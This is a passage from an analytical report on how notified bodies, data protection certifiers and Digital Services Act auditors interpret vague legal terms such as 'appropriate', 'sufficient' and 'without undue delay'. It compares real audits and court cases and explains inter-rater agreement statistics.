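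The ruling does not clearly cover the documents produced while standards are being drafted. The Commission argues that drafts, minutes and agendas have no legal effects and are therefore not part of EU law, so the judgment gives nobody a right to see them. The European Ombudsman's April letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), is more cautious, saying that the Court ruled on finished standards and did not decide whether there might also be an overriding public interest in disclosing agendas, minutes and lists of participants. An auditor who wants to know why the committee chose a particular word may therefore have no way to find out unless a member is willing to explain.

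Both judgments have been relevant to EN 18286 since 14 October 2026. People can ask the Commission for the text, and a national court that has to apply the standard can ask the Court of Justice what "effectiveness" means in it. The presumption of conformity may also protect a provider less than it expects. In the Irish case, the Court held that a similar presumption did not bind a national court deciding under ordinary sales law whether the stone was fit for use. On the same reasoning, an employer could win a lawsuit against the CV company over a defective tool, even if the company had fully complied with every standard.

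## How do certification bodies read open terms in practice?

Before hospitals in the EU can buy a program that looks for fractures on X-rays, a notified body usually has to approve it. The Medical Device Regulation requires such a program to have "sufficient accuracy" and its developers to follow the "state of the art". Notified bodies for medical devices therefore already interpret open terms much like those in the AI Act. Organisations that certify how companies handle personal data similarly have to decide which security measures are "appropriate".

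### The notified bodies' questions about medical AI

*Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024) lists questions about AI for manufacturers that want a certificate. Two associations of notified bodies, the European Team-NB and the German IG-NB, agreed on the list in November 2024. IG-NB had written the earlier versions alone. Most questions cite a law or a technical standard, so a reader can trace them back to an open term.

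| Question for the manufacturer | Open term behind it | What the notified body still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Does it "define sufficient accuracy, precision and stability" for measuring functions? | "Sufficient accuracy, precision and stability" (Medical Device Regulation, Annex I, section 15) | Whether the manufacturer's figures are good enough |
| Do its quantitative quality criteria match "the state of the art including available benchmarks"? | "State of the art" (Annex I, section 17.2) | Which benchmarks count, and how close the device must come to them |
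| Does it state the number of records and justify "why this is sufficient"? | An "appropriate" level of clinical evidence (Article 61), although the question itself cites only technical standards | Whether the justification is convincing |

In the first row, the Regulation requires the device to be accurate enough, while the questionnaire asks whether the manufacturer has defined how accurate is enough. A notified body can check for a definition much more easily than it can decide whether the device is accurate enough, which requires forming its own view of the manufacturer's figure.

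Other questions help by naming measures for the manufacturer to consider, such as sensitivity (the share of fractures the program finds) and specificity (the share of healthy X-rays it correctly clears). They also ask for a scientific justification of the quality criteria and for separate results on different features of the data.

Suppose the X-ray program finds 92 of 100 fractures in a test, and the best competing products find 90%. The program looks slightly better, but the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 85% to 96%. One notified body could accept this result and another could insist that the lower bound reach 90%, and both would be using the questionnaire properly.

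If only 10 of the 100 fractures were in children and the program found 8 of them, its true sensitivity for children could be anywhere from about 49% to 94%. The questionnaire asks the manufacturer to explain why its data sets are large enough to represent subgroups of patients, so a notified body that followed it would notice the problem. But the questionnaire gives no minimum number of children. It does suggest comparing the data with official statistics, scientific publications and registries, the kind of sources Auditor A needed to find out who applies for warehouse jobs.

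Documents alone cannot answer one question, because the manufacturer should assess during usability tests "whether users blindly trust the product or check the results". Somebody has to observe doctors using the program, so a warning on the screen would not be enough.

Some questions cite neither a law nor a standard, including five of the eight on labelling data. Team-NB and IG-NB present the questions as their own view of best practice and say that the list is neither complete nor mandatory. A manufacturer could therefore reject a question and show in another way that it meets the Regulation, but it would have to persuade the organisation that decides on its certificate.

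The associations come closest to a firm rule on devices that continue to learn while hospitals use them. Notified bodies do not normally consider these devices "certifiable", because learning can change their validated performance. The manufacturer can overcome this objection by ensuring that the device stays within the validated limits. A change that exceeds "a threshold" may require a new assessment, but the questionnaire does not specify it.

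The 2024 questionnaire leaves out the AI Act's specific requirements, which its publishers planned to add in a thorough revision. In its 30 June 2026 list of position papers, Team-NB (2026) still gave a December 2024 version as the active one.

### Combining the medical device rules with the AI Act

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) consists of representatives of all the member states and is chaired by a Commission official. In a set of questions and answers, the MDCG (2025) explains that a notified body will check the AI Act's requirements as part of its usual assessment of a device, and that the manufacturer can keep one set of technical documentation for both the AI Act and medical device law. The guidance is not legally binding, but the AI Act's board of member states has also endorsed it.

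The guidance narrows what an auditor can choose to check when assessing whether data is representative. It lists patient characteristics that the data should adequately cover, including age, sex, ethnicity, location and medical condition. It also mentions the place of use and the measurements that go into the system. A notified body that checked only age and sex would have trouble defending that choice.

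The guidance is less useful on how much data is enough. It calls for a sample of "adequate size", so that results can be "reasonably generalized" to the intended patients, but both of these terms are also open. For detail, it refers readers to the Commission's future guidelines and to the harmonised standards.

The MDCG treats human oversight as one way of controlling risk. Manufacturers should first make the design as safe as possible, then add protective measures such as alarms, and finally inform users about the remaining risks. The MDCG also warns that a highly autonomous surgical device should not let people intervene in critical parts of an operation if that would endanger the patient. An auditor who failed every system without a permanently available override would therefore misread "appropriate" oversight.

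The guidance also lets notified bodies keep working by sampling. For many medium-risk devices, a notified body has to examine the technical documentation of at least one representative device in each category or group before it issues a certificate. A manufacturer with eight similar AI programs in one group could thus get its certificate after the notified body had studied the documentation for one. The notified body would also audit the quality management system behind all eight and examine more files later. Until then, perhaps nobody outside the company would have checked whether the data for the other seven were sufficiently representative.

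### The PIP breast implants

Documents can also be false. The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) appointed the German notified body TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008 but never inspected its business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. In 2010, the French authorities established that PIP had filled implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards.

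Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that its inspectors could have discovered the fraud from delivery notes and invoices. A German appeal court disagreed and held that regular announced visits were enough as long as nothing suggested improper production.

The directive in force at the time required notified bodies to carry out "appropriate" inspections and said they "may" visit unannounced. Several parties told the Court of Justice that unannounced visits, product tests and checks of records were optional, and that notified bodies should have broad discretion over them.

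The Court agreed that notified bodies had no general duty to take any of these steps. But it held that their discretion had limits, because they could not do their job if they were free to ignore evidence of a problem. They therefore had to act "with all due diligence" and remain alert. If evidence suggested that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to establish whether the certificate could remain in force.

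The duty to investigate further begins when there is evidence of a problem, but an inspector who never opens the accounts is less likely to find any. Likewise, if the CV tool's auditor reads only the company's description of its 10,000 records, invented or duplicated applications will not arouse suspicion. Tracing a random sample of records to their sources would test whether the description is accurate.

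Palmer and Campbell (2017) explain in *Defective medical devices* that the Court recognised the protection of end users as the purpose of a notified body's role, but left national courts to decide whether TÜV Rheinland was directly liable. Those courts reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because the lower court had found no evidence that should have made TÜV Rheinland suspicious. In May 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case that other women had brought. The courts applied different national laws to different evidence, so the results do not strictly contradict each other. Still, a notified body could not have learned from the words "due diligence" alone how many invoices to check.

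### How authorities supervise notified bodies

The scandal led to more specific duties. Simmons & Simmons' *EU Court Ruling raises questions regarding Notified Body liability* notes that the Commission responded in 2013 by recommending unannounced audits at least once every three years. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 replaced part of the open term "appropriate inspections" with a number by making unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years. It also required notified bodies to test a sample of devices.

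The Regulation is also meant to make notified bodies interpret the law in the same way. Before a member state designates a notified body, its authority must assess the applicant together with experts from the Commission and other member states. These assessments can expose national habits, because a foreign expert may ask why a body accepts evidence that others would reject. After designation, the authority monitors the body and reviews a selection of its assessments of manufacturers' files.

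Notified bodies must also take part in a coordination group, where they can discuss difficult questions. The MDCG issues guidance for them, including *Questions and answers* (2025) on the requirements they must meet. Their associations publish position papers. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists consistent application of the medical device rules among the association's main aims.

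These measures have not made practice uniform. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) refers to "inconsistent and divergent interpretations" of the rules on quotations, timelines and the renewal of certificates. At renewal, some notified bodies examined a few selected documents, while others did almost as much work as for the original certificate.

The new regulation sets time limits, such as 90 days for assessing a product and 120 days for auditing a quality management system, although a notified body can pause these limits while it waits for answers. It also identifies the documents that matter for renewal, so that notified bodies do not repeat the first assessment. Notified bodies will have to publish figures on how long their assessments take and how closely their final charges match their quotes.

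The Commission's criticism concerns procedure and does not measure how often two notified bodies would disagree about whether the same X-ray program is accurate enough. But procedure can affect the verdict. A body that looks only at recent changes may miss outdated test data that a body rereading the entire file might notice. Published figures on time and cost will help manufacturers find a fast or cheap notified body, but will not show patients which one interprets "sufficient" most strictly.

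A wider reform could give notified bodies more discretion again. Their certificates for medical devices currently expire after five years. According to *Euro Roundup* (Taylor, 2026), the Commission wants to abolish this limit and have notified bodies review devices periodically, in proportion to the risk. That might save effort on simple devices, but it would replace a fixed limit with an open term.

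TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the reform would largely abolish unannounced audits. When the European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026, TÜV-Verband also objected to exemptions from the AI Act and to a reduction in independent checks. Its members, including TÜV Rheinland, earn money from such checks. Even so, the PIP case supports its point about unannounced audits, since announced ones gave the company time to prepare.

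### Data protection certificates

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a close parallel to the AI Act because it requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to keep personal data secure. What is appropriate depends on factors including the risk, the state of the art and the cost. Companies can have their data processing certified against detailed criteria. A national data protection authority or the European Data Protection Board, which brings those authorities together, must first approve the criteria.

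In its guidelines on certification, the Board asks for criteria that are uniform, verifiable and auditable, but also flexible enough for organisations of different types and sizes. These aims can conflict. A criterion that requires everyone to keep backups for 30 days is easy to audit, but it may be excessive for a village sports club and inadequate for a hospital. A criterion that requires backups "suited to the risk" fits both, but two auditors may disagree about whether either organisation meets it.

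Luxembourg's data protection authority adopted the first national scheme, GDPR-CARPA, in May 2022. The Board had examined the draft criteria that February and asked for a number of changes, so that authorities would apply certification criteria consistently. Through this review, which the notified bodies' questionnaire did not need to pass, public authorities from across the EU can object to a vague or incomplete criterion before any auditor uses it.

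GDPR-CARPA reduces auditors' discretion partly through its rules on evidence. Auditors work under ISAE 3000, the accountants' standard, and report on whether a company's controls worked over a period of time, so a company cannot pass just by showing a well-written security policy on the day of the audit. The scheme also excludes some difficult cases, such as processing aimed specifically at children under 16. Auditors therefore do not have to decide what is appropriate for these children, but the children do not benefit from the certificate.

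In October 2022, the European Data Protection Board approved Europrivacy as the first European Data Protection Seal, valid throughout the EU. Europrivacy combines core criteria for all applicants with additional checks for particular technologies and uses. A similar structure could suit AI audits, with common criteria for record-keeping and separate criteria that set the limits for hiring or surgery.

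A GDPR certificate lasts at most three years. It can help a company demonstrate compliance but does not reduce the company's legal responsibility, so a data protection authority can still conclude that a certified company's security was inadequate. The certificate is therefore weaker than the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

The Court of Justice interpreted "appropriate" security in December 2023, after hackers had stolen data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that a successful attack does not in itself prove that security was inappropriate. The organisation has to prove that its measures were appropriate, and a court must examine what they were, how the organisation applied them and what effect they had in practice. On this reading, a policy document is not enough to show compliance. An AI auditor could sensibly take the same approach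 to a CV tool that makes one bad recommendation.

### Early practice with AI

Spain was one of the first countries to turn the AI Act's requirements into practical advice. Its AI supervisory agency, AESIA, published 16 guides in December 2025. The guides came from a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies with 12 high-risk systems worked with officials on complying with the Act. Most of the guides cover a single subject, such as data, human oversight or risk management.

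The accompanying checklists help a company rate its progress on each measure and plan the remaining work. A rating is more informative than a yes or no, since a company may have written a procedure for stopping its system but never tried it. An auditor who uses the ratings still has to decide how much progress is enough. The guides give companies an early indication of how one supervisor interprets the Act, but they are not binding, and authorities in other member states may read the same articles differently.

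Other auditors already issue certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, even though this management standard has no legal effect under the Act. One of its controls requires a company to define and document its data quality requirements and make sure its data meet them, but the standard does not set a minimum. The CV company's 300 records from the smallest ethnic group would satisfy the control if the company required at least 200 from every group, but not if it adopted Auditor B's figure of 385. The auditor can still question a requirement that makes no sense for the product.

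ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the organisations that carry out these audits, including what their auditors need to know about AI and how much time an audit should take. These requirements should prevent a generalist from approving a complicated system after a brief audit, but they do not specify where competent auditors should set the limit for data quality.

The certificate from such an audit applies to the company's management system. It is easy to misread as approval of a product, but under the general rules for these audits, a company may not present it that way.

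Assessments by notified bodies under the AI Act have hardly begun. BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* reports that the testing company DEKRA was the first body accredited to audit high-risk biometric systems. Accreditation confirms that an organisation is competent to do the work, but a member state must also designate the organisation before it can act as a notified body.

Organisations that already assess medical devices might need a new designation for AI. After the 2026 amendment to the Act, Team-NB expected designation procedures to start in early 2027 at the earliest, because the EU and the member states first had to adopt implementing rules. That would leave less than two years to designate the organisations and assess products before the duties for medical AI apply in August 2028.

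Taylor (2025) reports in *Euro Roundup* that in October 2025 the association had already warned of a shortage of assessors. In its comments on the amendment, it added that late harmonised standards would complicate assessments and that countries might implement the rules differently. Its members have an interest in quick and simple designation. But if the standards are still missing when the first applications arrive, notified bodies will have to supply more of the criteria themselves, with little time to agree on them.

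## What did auditors do when the law left the terms to them?

Auditors of the largest online platforms have already had to find their own criteria quickly. In late 2024, 19 platforms and search engines published their first yearly audits under the Digital Services Act. The law was new, courts had hardly interpreted it, and nobody had written a standard for auditing it. The auditors had to give a separate verdict on each duty, including duties to act "without undue delay" and to write in "plain" language. Their reports are probably the largest public record of how private auditors handle vague legal terms.

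### Three verdicts

An audit covers all the platform's due-diligence duties under the Act, from the wording of its terms and conditions to its handling of systemic risks, as well as any codes of conduct it has signed. The platform chooses its own auditor. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes the main safeguards. The auditor must not have sold the platform non-audit services in the previous 12 months, cannot audit it for more than ten years in a row, and cannot accept a fee that depends on the result.

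The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/436 allows three verdicts on each duty. "Positive" means the platform complied, and "negative" means it did not. "Positive with comments" means the platform complied, but the auditor has remarks on the platform's benchmarks or recommends improvements that do not affect the verdict. An auditor who cannot reach reasonable assurance either way must explain why.

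A single negative verdict makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that meets 79 of 80 duties gets the same overall opinion as one that meets 10. An auditor can cause this by reading just one term strictly. A verdict of "positive with comments" lets the auditor criticise the platform without making the overall opinion negative. The platform then has a month to report on how it will respond, and it can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons.

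### Criteria from the company under audit

Before the audit, the platform must send the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. A benchmark can be a number, such as a deadline in hours, or the definition of a word. The auditor must define the audit criteria "on the basis of" this and other information about the platform's internal controls. According to a recital, if the platform complies by its own benchmarks but the auditor has remarks on them, the verdict should be "positive with comments".

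The Act requires platforms to handle users' complaints in a "timely" manner. Suppose a platform aims to decide complaints within 30 days and does so 99% of the time. An auditor who thinks 30 days is too long can say so in a comment, but the platform still passes.

Other parts of the regulation give the auditor a larger role. The platform may not influence the auditor's methods. The auditor should choose them according to whether a duty calls for "contextual interpretations by the auditing organisation". When checking the protection of minors, for example, the auditor should work out which measures would be appropriate and proportionate on that platform. The auditor must also judge the platform's measures to reduce systemic risks, partly by comparing the risks before and after the platform introduced those measures.

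A few months before the first reports appeared, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, predicted that the most important of these instructions would be the ones about benchmarks. They noted that the platform writes the benchmarks first and that an auditor's criticism of them was unlikely to lead to a worse verdict. They expected platforms and auditors to settle the benchmarks between themselves over the years, with little input from outsiders.

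### EY's audit of Facebook

The accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) audited ten of the 19 services, including Facebook. EY copied the text of the law into the space for audit criteria. Where Facebook had defined a term, EY added the definition and labelled it "Management's definition". Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, had expected auditors to explain what each duty requires, as a lawyer would.

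EY had agreed in its contract with Meta, Facebook's parent company, not to give "opinions of legal interpretation". In its report, EY made Meta responsible for interpreting the law and defining ambiguous terms. Holznagel found no place where EY gave its own interpretation of the Act or called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

This affected what EY could notice. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommender system (the software that chooses what users see) that does not rely on profiling them. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram offered such a feed but did not save a user's choice to use it, a problem EY did not mention. Facebook passes if the criterion is only that the option exists, but probably fails if users must be able to make an effective choice.

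EY took a similar approach to YouTube's assessment of its systemic risks. It inspected the scores and thresholds YouTube had used to rate each risk, but Holznagel found no clear sign that EY had questioned them or formed its own view of the risks. EY also stated that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms. The delegated regulation requires auditors to test algorithms only where they have reasonable doubts or consider tests necessary, but Holznagel argues that researchers, journalists and whistleblowers had already given them plenty of reasons for doubt.

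EY gave no verdict on 14 of Facebook's duties, because the Commission was investigating the company and might have evidence that EY had not seen. KPMG, another large accounting firm, did the same for six of TikTok's duties. As a result, the public learned least about the duties of most concern to the regulator. The Act does not exempt auditors from giving a verdict in this situation, and EY itself reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. It is hard to claim a high level of confidence while a regulator may hold contrary evidence, but the auditors could have published what they found and explained why they were unsure.

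### The platforms' definitions

The audits did reveal how platforms interpret the law, which outsiders had rarely seen. The table gives examples from Holznagel, Zornetta and two other studies of the first round: Chapman's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (2025), on recommender systems, and *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026), on duties that involve algorithms.

| Term in the Act | What it applies to | Platform's own definition |
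|---|---|---|
| "Timely" and "without undue delay" | Handling users' complaints | Facebook: 72 hours |
| "Without undue delay" | Sending moderation decisions to a public database | YouTube: four days |
| "Frequently" | Suspending people who post clearly illegal content | Facebook: from seven violations in a year, which lead to a 24-hour block in the country concerned |
| "Plain and intelligible language" | Explaining the recommender system | Pinterest: no acronyms or complex terminology; TikTok: suitable for a general audience with varying technical skills |
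| "Directly and easily accessible" | The setting that changes the recommender system | Pinterest: one click from a pop-up; Snapchat: available to all users; TikTok: redacted |
| "Reasonable certainty" | Knowing that a user is a minor, who must not see ads based on profiling | Meta: the age the user has stated |

Some of these definitions are easier to satisfy than the law's wording. For example, a setting could be available to all Snapchat users and still take eight taps to find. Holznagel finds Facebook's threshold of seven violations surprisingly generous to offenders.

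Meta defined "reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor by the age the user had stated. Article 28 gives this definition some support, since it also says that platforms need not process additional personal data to find out whether somebody is a minor. The definition still seems weak, because children can lie about their age. An auditor could have weighed the two provisions and explained which readings they permit. Solarova and colleagues report that EY accepted Meta's definition and gave a positive verdict. Meta also showed no ads to users it identified as minors, so nobody had to decide what counts as profiling, but this did not protect children who had given a false age.

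Even with an exact four-day deadline, EY had to decide how many late decisions were too many, because YouTube missed its deadline for 14% of its moderation decisions. Zalando, an online fashion shop, sent some decisions to the database several weeks late. Its auditor, Deloitte, said that this could not count as "without undue delay", so at least one large accounting firm was willing to interpret the phrase when the delay was long enough. Zornetta classes both results as "partly compliant", which seems to correspond to "positive with comments". Under the delegated regulation, such comments should not concern compliance itself, but Deloitte's remark does, so it does not fit that verdict well.

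### FTI's audit of X

The consultancy FTI Consulting, which audited X (formerly Twitter), was more willing to apply its own criteria. Article 14 requires terms and conditions to be in "clear, plain, intelligible, user-friendly and unambiguous language". FTI ran readability tests on X's terms and disclosed the benchmark it used.

Tests of this kind usually score a text by the length of its words and sentences, so two auditors who run the same test will get the same score. They are much less useful for judging whether a text is unambiguous. "We may remove posts that we think go too far" is easy to read, but users can't tell from it which posts are safe from removal. FTI's method therefore covers only some of the law's adjectives, but readers can see which ones it covers and debate the others.

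FTI also assessed X's handling of systemic risks while the Commission was investigating the same subject. It reported seeing no evidence that X had conducted its risk assessments "in a robust and effective way". In all, it gave X nine negative verdicts. X may have complied less than other platforms, so the number alone does not show that FTI was stricter.

FTI's work was uneven, too. According to Chapman, FTI lacked the resources to run the tests it had planned on X's recommender system. It found that X had properly submitted its moderation decisions to the public database, but Zornetta points out that X's own transparency report listed 19,828 automated actions against posts that broke its terms, while the database contained no decisions that X had marked as automated. Comparing the two would have revealed the mismatch.

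### One duty on eight platforms

Influencers must tell their audience when somebody has paid them to promote a product. Article 26(2) requires platforms to give users a way to declare such content and to make the declaration visible to others. Annabell's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors checked this duty on eight social media platforms, all of which passed.

Seven of the eight platforms offer a button or similar tool that adds a label to a post. X expects people to type a hashtag such as #ad instead. Both methods might be lawful, but the auditors checked different things before approving them. All eight asked the company's staff how the system worked, which was the only step the audits had in common. On the seven platforms with a tool, all the auditors looked at how to reach it, five checked whether the label was visible, and two checked whether it was available in the EU's languages. None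 of the reports proposed a threshold for how visible a label must be.

EY's audit of Pinterest seems to have looked at the labels for advertisers but overlooked the one for influencers. FTI may have asked for too much. It commented that X had no way to detect undeclared advertising except users' reports, although Annabell argues that the article only requires platforms to let people declare their advertising. FTI also recommended that X introduce a label, but X declined, citing the audit's positive verdict as one reason.

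The delegated regulation requires auditors to justify the size of their samples, but only Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn reported a sample size, which was a single video. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger et al., 2025) points out that posts still online show what users see after moderation but leave out everything the platform has removed. An auditor who samples only those posts cannot tell whether moderators wrongly deleted lawful speech. The paper adds that sample size and method often depend on the auditor's subjective judgment.

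### Three ways to test a setting

The audits of recommender systems show how one duty can turn into several tests. Article 27 requires platforms that offer more than one version of their recommender system to let users select and change the one they prefer at any time. Solarova and colleagues compared the audits of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok on this duty, on advertising to minors, and on advertising that targets people by sensitive data.

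EY checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach on Facebook and Instagram. For YouTube, it compared the recommendations before and after changing the setting. KPMG asked whether TikTok's setting had worked throughout the audit period and said it could not get enough evidence on all the changes to the system. A setting that had failed for three months but worked on the day of the audit would pass both of EY's tests but fail KPMG's.

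Auditors also differed in how they tested compliance with the rule against targeting ads by sensitive data, such as health or political opinions. EY found that YouTube gave advertisers no option to select such categories. KPMG tested whether TikTok blocked forbidden keywords. For Facebook and Instagram, EY cited contracts that made others responsible for the data in a campaign. None of these checks would show whether an advertiser had reached people with diabetes by targeting an interest in sugar-free recipes.

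Solarova and colleagues also noticed that auditors who admitted the limits of their work tended to reach less favorable verdicts, while unsupported claims of success accompanied positive ones. EY, for instance, wrote that it had validated "with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube could tell minors from adults, but published no accuracy figure. If this pattern is general, auditors' clients benefit from vague reports.

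The evidence for it is thin, however. The study covers four reports, and the frank admissions come from KPMG's audit of TikTok, so the pattern could reflect one firm or one platform. The study calls TikTok's worse verdicts negative, but Zornetta counted no negative verdicts for TikTok, only 11 "partly compliant" ones and six that KPMG withheld because of investigations. Solarova and colleagues also saw only the public reports, and EY may have given its accuracy figures in a confidential annex.

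### Verdicts by auditor

Zornetta counted the verdicts in all 19 reports. The table adds them up by auditor.

| Auditor | Services | Positive | Partly compliant | Negative | No verdict because of an investigation | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EY | 10 | 583 | 33 | 4 | 28 | 0 |
| Deloitte | 4 | 169 | 22 | 22 | 0 | 55 |
| KPMG | 3 | 162 | 38 | 4 | 25 | 0 |
| FTI | 1 (X) | 72 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
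| Holistic AI | 1 (Wikipedia) | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of these 1,305 results, 81% were positive and 3% negative. Booking.com and X received 26 of the 39 negative results. Deloitte produced 55 of the 57 inconclusive results, while EY, which audited more than twice as many services, produced none.

The firms audited different companies, so this does not prove that Deloitte demanded more evidence than EY. Booking.com alone accounts for 30 of the inconclusive results, and Deloitte reported serious gaps in the company's records. LinkedIn had no list of the steps and systems behind its transparency report, so Deloitte could not verify the figures. Still, at least one of the ten services EY audited probably had a similar gap. Two firms would have to audit the same platform over the same period to separate the auditor's effect from the platform's.

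The counts involve some interpretation. Annabell reports that X received "positive with comments" for influencer disclosures, but Zornetta's table has no "partly compliant" verdicts for X. A difference of one or two verdicts would hardly change the overall picture, but it is a reason not to rank platforms by small margins.

Wikipedia's perfect score also deserves some caution, because its auditor found it compliant with a duty to use the Commission's templates for transparency reports even though the rules containing those templates were not yet in force.

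### Why most auditors held back

The wording of the delegated regulation explains much of why some auditors held back from making their own judgments. It tells auditors to base their criteria on information from the platform, and EY did so almost literally. But FTI and Deloitte sometimes made their own judgments under the same rules, so the regulation allowed this restraint without requiring it.

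Habits from financial auditing probably explain some of the rest. Most of the auditors followed ISAE 3000, an accountants' standard that requires suitable criteria, and using management's definition is a convenient way to supply them. Solarova and colleagues add that accountants' usual techniques, such as inspecting documents, interviewing staff and repeating a procedure, suit systems that change little. A control on invoices that works today will probably work next month, but a recommender system may have been retrained on new data by then.

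FTI and Holistic AI did not use ISAE 3000, the accountants' standard, so their audits offer a rough check on this explanation. One found nine violations. The other found none and approved compliance with a duty that had not yet taken effect. Two cases are too few to show much, but auditing without the standard evidently does not guarantee a stricter audit.

Auditors may also have worried about liability. A firm that rejects its client's reading of the law risks a dispute with the client, and a firm that endorses it could face awkward questions if the Commission later disagrees. This worry could explain why EY refused to judge matters under investigation, but ordinary caution about incomplete evidence would explain it equally well, and FTI took the risk in a similar situation. The liability explanation is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial.

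Terzis and colleagues emphasise commercial incentives. The delegated regulation does not bar a platform's financial auditor from also doing this audit, and a firm in that position could lose a much larger contract by writing a harsh report. Platforms could also shop around for auditors with lenient benchmarks. The high share of positive verdicts could result from these incentives, but also from most platforms complying with most of their duties, many of which are simple.

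### Whether interpretation is the auditor's job

The auditors have a reasonable case for leaving interpretation to others. A private firm's reading of "timely" binds nobody, whereas the Commission can enforce its own reading and the courts can settle the question. If four firms set four different deadlines, platforms would face different rules depending on whom they hired. Before the regulation was final, according to Zornetta, large audit firms warned that leaving auditors to define the criteria would make results harder to compare and could undermine their independence.

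Holznagel replies that the Act requires auditors to "assess compliance" with the Act, and that the Commission's more detailed rules cannot replace that task. On this view, a platform's benchmarks can determine which metrics the auditor uses, but not what the law means. If they also determined its meaning, an auditor of Facebook would only be checking whether the company complies with its own interpretation. Holznagel accepts that audits would become more subjective but considers this an advantage, because disagreement among auditors, like disagreement among lower courts about a new law, helps everyone work out a common position.

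Holznagel has the better argument about the auditor's task, because a firm cannot really avoid interpreting the law when it judges whether a company complies with it. If EY concludes that Facebook handles complaints "without undue delay" because it answers within 72 hours, EY has accepted that 72 hours is soon enough, and declining to give a legal opinion only leaves out its reasons. The comparison with courts is weaker, because judges publish their reasoning and higher courts can correct them, so their disagreements can help settle what the law means. When an auditor doesn't explain its reading, other auditors have no reasoning to accept or reject.

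### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

These comparisons cover only the first round, so they cannot show whether auditors have since become more willing to interpret the law. The second round of reports followed in late 2025, and the third was due a year later. At least one platform, AliExpress, appears to have changed auditors. KPMG audited it in the first round, but Zornetta's references list a December 2025 audit of it by FTI.

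Auditors in the later rounds had more official material to work with. Since July 2025, platforms have had to collect data for their transparency reports according to the Commission's templates. That should settle some of the disputes from the first round, such as whether Google could combine figures for several services. The Code of Conduct on Disinformation also came under the audit duty in July 2025, so auditors now have to check the specific commitments made by platforms that signed it.

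In the same month, the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, which do not accept a user's own statement as an adequate way to establish age where a platform needs to know it. The guidelines concern the general duty to protect minors, not the ban on profiling them for ads, but they make Meta's definition of "reasonable certainty" harder to accept without comment.

In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ruled at first instance that Meta had to remember a Facebook user's choice of a feed that doesn't use profiling. The judges considered the purpose of the rule, which was to give users a real choice. EY had not raised the question, though an auditor could have used the same reasoning a year earlier.

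FTI, the stricter auditor of the first round, concluded that X gave outside researchers the access to public data that the Act requires. The Commission found otherwise, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three violations of the Act, including its failure to provide that access.

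## Do different assessors reach the same verdict?

The platform audits don't show whether a second firm would have reached the same verdicts. To find out, at least two assessors have to judge the same material independently. Researchers have tried this with invented AI systems, and inspectorates with real schools and nursing homes.

### How to measure agreement

Suppose two assessors check the same ten files on AI systems. Both pass five files, both fail three, and they disagree about the other two. They agree on 80% of the files, but some of that agreement could be chance, because two people tossing coins would agree about half the time.

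Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for luck. It compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement to expect if somebody shuffled all the verdicts at random:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

The assessors disagreed about 2 of 10 files, so the observed disagreement is 0.20. Between them they gave 20 verdicts, 12 passes and 8 fails. Two verdicts drawn at random from those 20 would differ with probability 2 × 12 × 8 ÷ (20 × 19), or about 0.505. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.505, or about 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

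Now suppose both assessors pass eight files and disagree about two. They still agree on 80%, but with 18 passes and only 2 fails, they would disagree on about 19% of files by chance. Alpha falls to about −0.06 because the assessors never agreed on a failure. This could easily happen in AI audits. In the first platform audits, 81% of verdicts were positive, so two auditors could agree most of the time and still rarely agree on a violation.

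Alpha is also unstable in small samples. If the assessors in the first example had both passed one of the disputed files, alpha would have risen from 0.60 to 0.79.

Many studies report kappa instead, which corrects for chance in a similar way. Cohen's kappa is for two assessors and Fleiss' kappa is for more. When assessors give scores instead of a pass or a fail, researchers often weight the disagreements, so that a gap between 1 and 5 counts more than one between 4 and 5.

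There is no standard minimum for agreement between assessors. Krippendorff recommended at least 0.80 but would accept 0.667 for tentative conclusions. In 1977, the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed a popular scale for kappa that calls anything from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". A score of 0.65 is therefore "substantial" on their scale but below Krippendorff's minimum even for tentative conclusions.

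Neither convention accounts for how many verdicts an audit needs. A high-risk system must meet all the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act. If two assessors had a 90% chance of agreeing on each of those seven articles, independently of the others, they would agree on all seven only 48% of the time.

### Lawyers and invented AI systems

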